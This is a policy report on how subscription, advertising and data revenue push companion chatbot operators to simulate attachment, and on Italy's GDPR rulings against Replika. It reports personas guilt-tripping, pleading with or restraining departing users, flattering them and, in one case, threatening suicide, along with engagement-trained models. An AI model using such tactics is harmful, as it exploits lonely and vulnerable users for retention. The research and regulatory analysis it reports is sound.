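# Regulating commercial incentives for companion chatbots to simulate personal attachment

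## What are companion chatbots, and how does attachment earn money?

A companion chatbot is an AI system that sustains a human-like personal relationship with a user over many conversations. It may play a friend, a romantic partner, a mentor or a fictional character, and it is available at any hour. The company that offers it to the public, called the operator, earns more when users stay, return and pay, so it has a reason to make the relationship feel strong. Lawmakers in many places now want to limit what operators may do to earn that income. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counts almost 100 chatbot bills in US state legislatures in 2026, and 16 states that had passed one by the end of July.

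Chatbots are about 60 years old. ELIZA (1966) imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and returning scripted lines, and it often repeated itself or lost track of the conversation when a user strayed from the script. Companion chatbots now run on large language models, which learn to predict the next word by training on very large collections of text. Developers then tune the model with human feedback. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) explains that this process rewards the model for the responses people prefer.

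A language model on its own has no fixed name and carries nothing over from one chat to the next. To turn it into a companion, the operator or the user writes a persona with a name, a history, a way of speaking and apparent feelings. The app sends this description to the model with each new message. It also stores facts and passages from earlier chats and includes the relevant ones, so the persona can ask on Tuesday how Monday's job interview went. A relationship role, such as girlfriend, best friend or coach, sets the tone. Given this text, the model readily produces expressions of affection, need or loyalty towards the user, as a person in that role would. This report calls such output simulated attachment.

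Replika and Character.AI are the two best-known examples. Replika's maker describes it as a "personal chatbot companion" for anyone who wants a friend without judgment or drama, and lets the user choose a relationship status. It has millions of monthly users, and about half of its users in 2022 had a romantic relationship with the chatbot, according to a Harvard Business School case that the Congressional Research Service cites. Character.AI offers many personas. Its users can talk to versions of Harry Potter, Elon Musk or a favourite anime character, or create their own character with a background and a manner of speech. The company has barred people under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters.

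People also turn for company to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These have the same conversational tone, can recall earlier exchanges, and in many cases will go along with a conversation that becomes intimate. JCOTS concludes that policy cannot meaningfully separate "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying models and from design features that both share. Statutory definitions vary in where they separate the two. The JCOTS argument is persuasive about harm, but the two kinds of product differ more commercially. Someone may pay for ChatGPT to get help with code or letters, and would keep paying if it became rather curt, whereas the operator of a companion app has little to sell apart from the relationship.

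### How many people use chatbots for company

Estimates of companion chatbot use range from 4% to more than 70%, and much of the difference comes from how the question is worded. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. They found that 10% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 4%, or roughly ten million people, had used one for companionship. Among adults under 30, the shares were 20% and 7%, according to Pew's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026).

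Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reported a much larger number, classifying 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". This group included anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, the first of which was to amuse oneself. Two-thirds of the group had used AI for entertainment, but only 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Those who turned to it when lonely make up about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%, so the two surveys probably agree about companionship in the ordinary sense.

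The Elon survey is more useful as evidence about which products people use. Among companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Those who used ChatGPT did not necessarily confide in it, but so few used Character.AI that much of the personal conversation probably takes place on general-purpose chatbots. Some users had partly built their own companion by naming their chatbot (19%) or customising its personality (16%). Nearly a third (31%) considered it a friend, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters.

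Surveys of teenagers differ even more. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), from the American child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes companion use as mainstream behaviour among 13- to 17-year-olds, though its count may include general-purpose chatbots. According to slides by Robb, the survey's lead author, 33% of teenagers use companions for social interaction and relationships. In autumn 2025, McClain, Anderson and colleagues asked 1,458 teenagers of the same ages about particular uses for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). They found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The two surveys mostly agree when the question is narrow, as Common Sense Media's figure for emotional or mental health support is also 12%.

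A later survey suggests that confiding in AI is common at younger ages as well. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports on a March 2026 poll of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Of those who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about a third of all the children in the sample. A quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. The question was broader than Pew's, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that the practice has grown.

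*Me, myself and AI* (Autonomy, 2025) reports that four in five Britons aged 18 to 24 have interacted with an AI companion, and about half of those are regular users. The widest survey, by Gallup, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that in most countries these users were more likely to rate the relationship as middling than as either good or bad (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). These users also reported more loneliness than other respondents, though Gallup could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI or the other way round. The direction matters less for the economics of the product, because on average an operator's customers value an attentive persona more than other people would.

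### What each source of income rewards

Operators can earn money from subscriptions, one-off in-app purchases, advertising and conversation data. Many combine several of these with a free version to attract users.

Replika offers simple chat for free, and its paid plans (Pro, Ultra and Platinum) add features such as role-play options, image generation and the ability to customise the relationship status. The company is therefore partly selling a change in the relationship. After the first payment, revenue depends on how long the subscriber stays. Companies usually measure this by churn, the share of subscribers who cancel in a given month.

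An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how much churn matters. Suppose a subscription costs *p* dollars a month and a constant fraction *c* of subscribers leaves each month. A new subscriber pays *p* in the first month, is still there to pay in the second with probability 1 − *c*, in the third with probability (1 − *c*)², and so on. Expected revenue over the whole subscription is then

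*p* + *p*(1 − *c*) + *p*(1 − *c*)² + … = *p*/*c*.

A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in an average of $200 in total if monthly churn is 10%, and $250 if it is 8%. To earn $250 at 10% churn, the operator would have to charge $25 a month, which might itself drive people away. The gains grow as churn falls, so a further drop from 8% to 6% adds about $83. Real churn is seldom constant, since many people leave early and those who remain tend to be loyal, but the operator still earns more when subscribers stay longer. It therefore has a financial incentive to make them more reluctant to cancel, whether through a better product or a persona that seems hurt by the idea of their leaving.

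Running costs complicate this, because every reply uses computing power and a flat-fee subscriber who talks all day costs more to serve than one who drops in each evening. Suppose in the same example that a subscriber costs $5 a month to serve. At 10% churn, the operator keeps $15 a month for an average of ten months, or $150. If it cuts churn to 8% by encouraging more conversation, and the cost rises to $8, it keeps $12 a month for an average of twelve and a half months, again $150. An operator selling subscriptions therefore gains more from a lasting bond than from long hours of use. The two often go together, but a rule that limits only session length would leave the main incentive in place.

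An app can instead sell single items, such as a picture, a voice message, or a gift or outfit for the persona. Its income then depends on the number of purchases, and a few heavy spenders may bring in more than many users who pay nothing. The best moment to offer an item is when the user's feeling for the persona is strongest, which gives the company an incentive to intensify that feeling.

A chatbot app funded by advertising can earn more when users stay longer, because it has more chances to show them ads. Character.AI has tested advertising in its social feed, where, according to the business-research site Sacra, brands can place ads beside AI content that users have made. This model, most familiar from social media, gives companies the plainest motive for engagement optimization, which means training or designing a product to increase time spent, return visits or retention.

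Data bring in money less directly. The Congressional Research Service notes that some developers train their systems on people's messages and the chatbot's replies. An operator that does this benefits when users talk more and disclose more, and attachment encourages both. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, although only 31% had a lot of or complete trust that their conversations were private.

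Character.AI's accounts show that attachment does not automatically produce profit. 刘 (2026), in *一家AI明星公司申请破产* ("A star AI company files for bankruptcy"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives figures from the company's then chief executive, Karandeep Anand: more than 20 million monthly users, an average of 75 minutes of use a day, and annualized revenue of just over $30 million. That is about $1.50 per monthly user per year. If all of it had come from subscriptions at $10 a month, about 250,000 people, or little more than 1% of users, would have been paying. Anand conceded that the company had not made revenue a priority before 2025, when it began to push subscriptions and advertising, and running the service still cost millions of dollars a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports from the company's October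 2026 bankruptcy filings that it was still spending more cash than it took in.

This seems more likely to strengthen the commercial incentive than to weaken it. A company with devoted users, high running costs and little income is under pressure to earn more from their devotion, and may have less money to spend on safeguards.

### Disclosure and design, deception and manipulation

Lawmakers who want to change this conduct can use two main kinds of rule. A disclosure rule requires the operator to tell users something, such as that they are talking to an AI, and relies on users to act on it. A design rule restricts how the operator builds the product or how the product may behave. For example, it could forbid a persona to plead with a user who is saying goodbye, as personas in some apps do. A design rule affects the incentive more directly, but someone has to define the forbidden behaviour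 and detect it.

Deceiving users is different from manipulating them. Deception, in the everyday sense, produces a false belief, such as the belief that a human is typing the replies. Manipulation steers a choice by playing on loneliness, guilt or some other weakness, and it can work on a person who believes nothing false. In the Elon survey, 36% of companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being, while one respondent wrote that AI does not care but is good at making people feel as if it does. A notice might correct the belief of the 36%, but that respondent would learn nothing new from it.

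## How do the apps keep users attached, and with what effects?

A user can know that a persona has no feelings and still find it hard to leave. Companion apps encourage this through what the persona writes, the screens and payments around the chat, and the way developers train the underlying model. Two studies look closely at the persona's writing and the surrounding screens and payments. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults, on products ranging from Replika and Character.AI to ChatGPT, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat logs. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) followed a fixed script through five popular apps (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, Linky and HiWaifu) in November 2025, before and after paying, and recorded every feature that seemed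 manipulative or human-like. Both studies are good evidence that the techniques exist, but neither had a comparison group, so they cannot show how much attachment any one technique causes.

### Techniques in the chat and the app

Expressions of need are probably the oldest technique. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, traces them to the Tamagotchi, a toy from 1996 with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. The sociologist Sherry Turkle argued at the time that people feel they are in a relationship with such machines even when they know the machine understands nothing. A language model can express need far more fluently than a toy. One student Chen and Hiniker interviewed told his companion that he was tired of studying. The companion replied by asking whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it.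 Another participant's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved it, and continued to ask however much she reassured it.

Rauh and colleagues found expressions of vulnerability and longing from the first conversations onwards. When they announced that they would unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the personas responded with sadness or asked them to justify the decision, and Nomi's personas pleaded with them to stay. In the most extreme case, from the interviews, a Character.AI persona threatened suicide when a young woman tried to end the relationship. Another user had written that persona, basing it on a character with a mental illness from a novel the young woman had not read. The threat may therefore have come from the character description rather than from the company's training, though the company still delivered it to her.

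Users also describe memory as a reason for growing attached. Several of the young adults felt that a companion cared about them because it brought up a small detail from days before. Experimental evidence for this is fairly weak. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 UK adults were randomly assigned a chatbot with or without access to their earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory of them at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. Yet those whose chatbot had access did not like it any better, and on a 100-point scale from tool to friend they placed it only three points closer to friend. Warmth could also be mistaken for memory. Among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a warmer one rated it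 13 points more personalised. Memory may matter more over a year than over a month, but on this evidence attachment depends mostly on the persona's manner.

All five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested nudged users to return regularly, through notifications, daily rewards or a persona that expressed worry about the user's absence. Linky and Paradot give users virtual currency for turning on notifications. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the persona supposedly did and thought while the user was away, and some entries seem to invite personal disclosures. Linky sends many messages without making clear which come from AI characters and which from other users, so a new user may be mistaken about who is writing. While one woman in the interviews was visiting her boyfriend, her Character.AI companion sent possessive notifications asking why she was with a person and not with it.

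Flattery, by contrast, can arise without developers intending it. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them and make them feel good, so tuning a model with human feedback makes such replies more common. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily, and it replied that backing away from difficulty was "a very smart thing to do". She came to trust its judgment more and asked for it more often.

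Meta has tested on its own users how training for approval changes a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to predict which replies would earn a "love" reaction, a signal that correlates with users coming back. It then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving this prediction no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight, and randomly assigned users to them. Love reactions rose with the weight, most of all in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the clearest change in the replies was a more positive and bubbly tone. The most heavily trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, probably because a warm goodbye easily earns a love reaction. Training on conversation length would be expected to have the opposite effect, so regulators need to know which signal developers chose in order to anticipate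 how a chatbot will behave.

Companion apps can sell the relationship itself piece by piece. Replika, Linky and Paradot assign a level to the user's "relationship" with a persona, and higher levels unlock features such as greater intimacy. Paradot tells users that their persona is forming memories, then shows them a subscription offer when they try to read those memories. In Replika, the avatar stands in the background of the subscription screen and expresses pleasure when the user buys it something. All five apps use virtual currencies, which make it harder for users to see how much real money they have spent, and four were unclear about how to unsubscribe.

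Rauh and colleagues counted 276 dark patterns in the five apps. Most were familiar from other software, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross. The annotators disagreed most often about the newer kinds, including whether a persona's message of thanks after a purchase was a dark pattern. Anyone drafting a design rule will have the same difficulty deciding what counts. The count covers only what a new user sees, and it does not measure whether these features change what people do.

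### Models trained on engagement

Stronger evidence about behaviour comes from companies that trained their models to increase engagement and then published the results. An early example is the operator of Chai, an app for chatting with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, its researchers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used users' behaviour as a cheaper signal than human ratings.

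The method has three steps. The team first trained a language model on novels and other literature, having found that ordinary dialogue made it bland. Next, it labelled millions of past replies automatically. In the simplest scheme, a reply *r* counted as engaging (*y* = 1) if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages, and as unengaging (*y* = 0) if the conversation ended sooner. A second, smaller model learned from these labels to estimate

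*R*(*r*) = P(*y* = 1 | *r*, the conversation so far),

which is the probability that a given reply will keep the user talking. Finally, whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted several replies, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest *R*. Nobody told the system to be affectionate or needy. If such replies kept people talking, it would select them, and the same goes for a good joke or a cliffhanger.

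The company tested this on live users. Conversations grew by up to 70% compared with a chatbot without the selection step. For a separate test of retention, it gave different versions to groups of new users, at least 10,000 in each, and followed them for 30 days. The results depended on the label:

| What the selection model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
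|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10 of every 100 newcomers would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have kept 13. The results also fit the economics of subscriptions, where an operator earns more from a lasting bond than from long hours of use. The model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention, while avoiding replies that annoyed users doubled the gain in retention and barely lengthened conversations. High retention doesn't prove manipulation, because retention can also rise when the product gets better. But the system couldn't distinguish users who returned out of pleasure from those who returned out of guilt, because both produced the same label.

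The chatbot in those tests was tiny by current standards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta has since applied a more elaborate version of the idea to far larger models. Meta lets people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger create and share AI characters. Between early 2024 and September 2025, it developed 15 successive models for these characters, with the stated goal of improving engagement. In each round, Meta collected conversations from real users, had trained annotators rank alternative replies by how engaging they were, and used the rankings to build reward models that guided the next version. It also trained models to predict what users would do, and used two of these predictions to help choose training examples: whether the user would continue within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs up.

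After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared eight new models with their predecessors in seven-day randomized tests. Seven of the new models increased engagement, by up to 8.8% for what the company calls breadth and 19.4% for what it calls depth. Meta relied more on human judgment than Chai did, because Nie and colleagues found the behavioural signals too noisy to serve as the main reward. They also trained the characters to follow their descriptions and filtered the data for safety. Even so, the paper shows that a very large operator has deliberately optimized social chatbots for engagement.

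Because users were randomly assigned, both cases provide strong evidence that the training made people chat more or return more often. The companies did not report whether users became more attached, lonelier or happier. It is also hard to say how common the practice is, because chatbot platforms rarely disclose what their training rewards (*When Chatbots Accommodate*, 2026).

### What happens when users say goodbye

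An operator's interest and a user's wish conflict most plainly when the user is trying to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises the best-known research on manipulation by companion chatbots, which studies this conflict. De Freitas, who studies marketing at Harvard Business School, and his colleagues analysed existing conversations, audited apps and ran preregistered experiments, for which they published their analysis plans in advance.

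Users can close a chatbot app without saying goodbye, but in conversations from three sources, nearly a quarter of them announced that they were leaving. They did so more often after longer exchanges. A goodbye is therefore a common and easily detected signal that a user is about to stop generating revenue.

For the audit, the team chose six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. The researchers collected 200 responses from each app, 1,200 in total. Although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", no human user was saying goodbye. Two of the researchers then sorted the responses, with very high agreement, into six kinds of manipulation:

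- premature exit, which suggests that the user is leaving too soon;
- fear of missing out, which offers something worth staying for;
- emotional neglect, which implies that leaving will hurt the persona;
- emotional pressure to respond, usually in the form of insistent questions;
- ignoring the goodbye and carrying on;
- physical or coercive restraint, in which the persona acts as if the user needed its permission to go.

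The often-quoted rate of 37% covers five of the six apps. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its responses, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, for a total of 374 out of 1,000 responses. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none, and including it would lower the rate to 31%. De Freitas described the 37% result as "over one-third" in an April 2026 summary, and Karpas, who interviewed him for a podcast that August, rounded it to nearly 40%. The figure of nearly half in one passage of the original paper does not match the paper's counts.

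About a third of the flagged responses behind the 37% figure fall into the mildest category, premature exit. A typical example is "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say out of politeness. Without this category, the rate for the five apps would be roughly a quarter, which is still high for a conversation of four exchanges, in which no relationship has had time to develop.

The experiments tested whether the tactics work. By the paper's count, they involved 3,300 US adults, although the final samples of the three studies add up to 3,458. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, worded as in the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people only read such an exchange, set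 in an imaginary app, and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
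| Pressure to respond | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics made people stay longer and write more. The famous 14-fold rise is in the number of messages people sent after the chatbot said, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The multiple is large because most people in the neutral group sent nothing. The average was about a quarter of a message in that group and 3.6 with the tactic. The strongest tactic added less than a minute and a half to the conversation. That would matter to an operator selling advertising across many millions of conversations, but the experiment does not show that these farewells keep people chatting for hours.

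The comparison also slightly favours the tactics, because the neutral reply wished the user a peaceful day and closed the conversation, whereas the hook invited an answer. An honest question might also have prolonged the chat. Much of the extra engagement consisted of users trying to leave again. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75% of the participants had restated their intention to go, and 43% had answered politely, some of them reassuring Jessie that they would be back later.

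People who received the hook were more curious than others, which partly explained why they stayed longer. Anger helped to explain the additional messages and words after the other tactics, but not the additional time, which fits a short burst of objection such as "You can't stop me". Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. They may not feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they met 15 minutes earlier. Participants reported these feelings after the chat had ended, so the explanation is less certain than the finding that the tactics prolong conversations. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five minutes and after 15. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but did not change enjoyment.

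Heavy-handed tactics can backfire on companies. Readers of the imaginary exchange were much more inclined to quit the app, and to warn others about it, after emotional neglect or coercive restraint. Their agreement that the company deserved to be sued rose from 17 points to 31 after emotional neglect and 37 after coercive restraint. The hook, in which the chatbot hints that it has something more to say, had no such effect on any of these measures, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. It ought to concern regulators more than the heavy-handed tactics do, because an operator that follows its own interest will presumably drop the tactics that users punish and keep the hook. According to De Freitas, later analysis found that people who perceive an intention to manipulate become less responsive to curiosity, which gives them some defence.

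The research does not prove that any company designed these farewells. De Freitas and his colleagues leave open whether they come from engagement training, instructions to the model or a side effect of fine-tuning. Popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI may also be written as possessive lovers. The contrast with Flourish is suggestive, but Flourish differs from the other apps in purpose, ownership and audience, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the profit motive. The link to engagement training is also unclear, because Chai, which had published a method for such training, produced the fewest manipulative farewells of the five. Legislators may not need to establish intent, however, since a rule could forbid the behaviour whatever its cause, and an operator can run the same audit on its own product.

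### Loneliness, dependence and wellbeing

Companion chatbots can manipulate people, but they may also benefit them. De Freitas's own review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students given a wellness companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who were not given one.

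The results are less favourable when the alternative is continuing contact with a person. In another experiment in the review, texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a companion chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot's value depends on what it replaces. It may benefit someone who would otherwise have watched videos alone but leave someone who would have written to a classmate worse off.

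None of this shows whether the simulated attachment itself helps. The trial by Kirk and colleagues, including researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, comes closest to answering that question because it varied the chatbot's manner and little else. The team identified a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponded to relationship-seeking, which meant expressing emotion, claiming experiences, disclosing things about itself and showing interest in a bond. They added or subtracted this direction at different strengths to produce five versions of the same chatbot, from cold and formal to intensely warm. The 2,028 participants, representative of UK adults, each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional matters, and others discussed British policy.

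In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, because the relationship-seeking versions had become less engaging and the others more so. People nevertheless grew more attached. The sadness they felt when conversations ended increased during the month and was on average six points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. Participants who used these versions also felt better understood by the chatbot (by ten points) and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (by six), though their sense of being understood declined over the month.

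Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of wanting from liking, a pattern known from addiction research in which people seek something more while enjoying it less. Of all participants, 23% showed it to some degree. The researchers estimate that one more person showed it for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cool one, and one more for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional topics. The pattern is a trend in a person's ratings over four weeks, which falls far short of a diagnosis of dependence.

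The warm versions had no measurable lasting effect on wellbeing. They lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation, by 2.5 points, but this effect faded. After a month, the difference in emotional health between warm and cool versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a large average effect in either direction unlikely. Participants who discussed emotional matters ended up slightly worse off (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics, but no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. The emotional conversations may therefore have failed to help rather than caused harm.

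This is consistent with the experiments on loneliness, because those compared a companion with other ways of spending time, whereas Kirk's team compared a warm chatbot with a cool one. Together, the findings suggest that people may benefit from having something to talk to, and that the persona's displays of longing increase attachment without adding to that benefit. If that is right, a rule against such displays would do little harm to users' wellbeing, though users would enjoy the chatbots somewhat less, at least at first. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the most intense version put people off. On the researchers' scale, the typical general-purpose model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment, so a rule aimed only at extreme personas would miss much of the behavior that builds attachment.

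The trial is much less informative about heavy users. Its 21 sessions of five to ten minutes add up to three and a half hours at most. Character.AI's chief executive said its users average 75 minutes a day, and a user at that rate would pass the trial's total within three days. The participants were also adults from the general population, who had not sought out a companion and did not choose its name or face.

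*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about 11 a day each. The researchers randomly varied whether people typed or spoke and what kind of topic they discussed, and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants who used the chatbot most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. This finding is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomize how much people used the chatbot. Chatting for hours may isolate some people, while others may chat for hours because they are already isolated, and both probably happen.

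Averages can also hide people who respond in opposite ways. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it, for better or worse. The young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) differed in this way. One woman said that her companion reminded her to take her medication and that she now took it more reliably. A man whose companion helped him cope with exam stress stopped taking his medication and left therapy, which he also considered an improvement. Neither account shows what would have happened without the chatbot, but the man's shows why a user's satisfaction is a poor guide to safety.

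The same caution applies to the deaths that families have attributed to chatbots in lawsuits. Individual cases can show that a product failed to respond to someone in danger, and they may justify safeguards without any statistics. But we can't tell from them how often such harm occurs, or how many people a companion has helped through a bad night. A catastrophe that is rare among millions of users would hardly change the average in a trial of 2,000 people, so the null result for wellbeing doesn't rule it out.

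Better evidence would have to come from people who use companion apps heavily and by choice. There are few studies of such users because researchers have little access to the apps' data, according to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025). The operators have this data and could run the studies themselves. Chai and Meta already randomly assign thousands of people to different models and count how often they return. Adding a short loneliness questionnaire to such a test would show whether the version that keeps users longest also leaves them less lonely.

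## What did Italy decide about Replika?

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has issued three decisions under privacy law against Luka Inc., the San Francisco company behind Replika. In February 2023, an emergency order stopped Luka from using the data of people in Italy. The Garante suspended that order on six conditions in June 2023, and fined the company €5 million in April 2025. European regulators can act against companion apps under privacy law, without a statute written for chatbots, because the conversations that operators store are personal data.

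All three decisions apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It governs the "processing" of personal data, which covers almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, including storing a chat message and generating a reply to it. The rules that matter here are these:

- Article 5 requires processing to be lawful, fair and transparent, and limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation).
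- Article 6 requires one of six legal bases for each use of data. The three relevant to a chatbot are the person's consent, a contract with the person, and a legitimate interest of the company that the person's own interests do not override.
- Articles 12 and 13 require the company to explain clearly what it does with the data.
- Articles 24 and 25 require it to build data protection into the product from the start, and to be able to prove that it has done so.

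For the most serious breaches, a regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The emergency order of February 2023

The Garante acted on press reports by journalists who had tested Replika and described risks to children and, more generally, to emotionally fragile people. It then examined the app itself and set out its findings in its emergency order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023). Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it did not block users who explicitly said they were children. Reviewers in the app stores had complained of sexually inappropriate content. The stores rated the app for people over 17, while Luka's terms of service allowed anyone aged 13 or over to use it with a parent's permission.

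The authority's president issued the order alone, under a rule for cases too urgent to wait for a board meeting. The order took effect as soon as Luka received it. It covered everyone in Italy, including adults, partly because Replika had no way to identify which users were children.

Much of the legal reasoning also concerned children. Luka disclosed so little in its privacy policy that the Garante could not tell which legal basis the company relied on to process personal data. The Garante could rule out a contract in the case of minors, because Italian law does not let them enter into contracts for a service that takes so much of their personal data.

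Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and work towards finding love. The Garante considered that these features could themselves increase the risk to vulnerable users, because they mostly act on a person's mood. No other passage in the Italian decisions comes as close to treating emotional influence as a hazard in its own right, but the order cites no research for the point and does not treat it as a separate breach.

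### Six conditions and a paid "romantic" version

Luka blocked access from Italy and twice asked the Garante to revoke the order. According to the Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka argued that it did not offer Replika to minors, that it had chosen the highest age rating Apple allows, and that it collected little data at registration and never used conversations for advertising. It had also restricted sexual conversations to people who were already active users on 1 February 2023.

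Luka also argued that users who volunteer intimate details in a chat have thereby given explicit consent to their use. A company usually needs such consent under Article 9 of the GDPR, which gives extra protection to data about matters such as health and sex life. The argument is convenient for Luka because its product encourages people to confide. The Garante cited Article 9 in its emergency order but left it out of the formal charges, and it never ruled on the argument.

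After a hearing on 31 May 2023, Luka offered to end sexual conversations in Italy and relaunch Replika there in free and paid versions, with romantic but not sexual content in the paid version. Luka presented the charge as a safeguard, since a payment card would serve as an additional check on age. The check is weak because a teenager can use a parent's card. The plan also suited Luka's commercial interest, as it made romance the feature that Italian users would pay for.

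The Garante suspended the emergency order on 22 June 2023, eight days after Luka put this plan in writing. It required the company to:

1. show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they register and before they enter the service;
2. put an age gate, a screen asking for the user's date of birth, on every registration page;
3. add a "cooling-off period", so that a child whom the gate turns away cannot simply type in another date;
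4. give users an easy way to exercise their rights, including the rights to object and to have data erased;
5. submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly by analysing the language they use;
6. submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies, so that the chatbot would not repeat them.

The first four requirements were due by 28 July 2023, and the Garante tied the last two to the date of the relaunch. Luka replied on 14 July that it had met all six. None of them deals with romantic content, charging for it, or how a persona behaves towards an adult.

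### The breaches found in 2025

The Garante sent Luka formal charges on 27 February 2024. The company neither replied nor asked for a hearing, so the Garante relied on Luka's earlier letters in decision no. 232 of 10 April 2025. It found three groups of breaches in Replika as the service stood on 2 February 2023, the day of the emergency order.

**Legal basis.** Luka told the authority that it processed messages so that the chatbot could answer them, and justified this by its contract with the user. It said it also used data to improve the language model, for which it claimed a legitimate interest. This data included users' reactions to replies (such as "like", "love" or "offensive"), their ratings of how a conversation had left them feeling (happy, neutral or sad) and short snippets of chat, from which Luka said it removed names and other identifiers. These signals resemble the "love" reactions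 that Meta used to train its chatbot to win users' approval.

In the privacy policy in force in February 2023, Luka told users that it processed data when the service required it, when they had consented, or when the company was "otherwise authorized to do so under the data protection laws". The policy did not connect any of these grounds to a particular use, and it did not mention training. Luka later produced an impact assessment that did separate the two purposes, but it was undated, so it could not prove that the company had done this before the emergency order.

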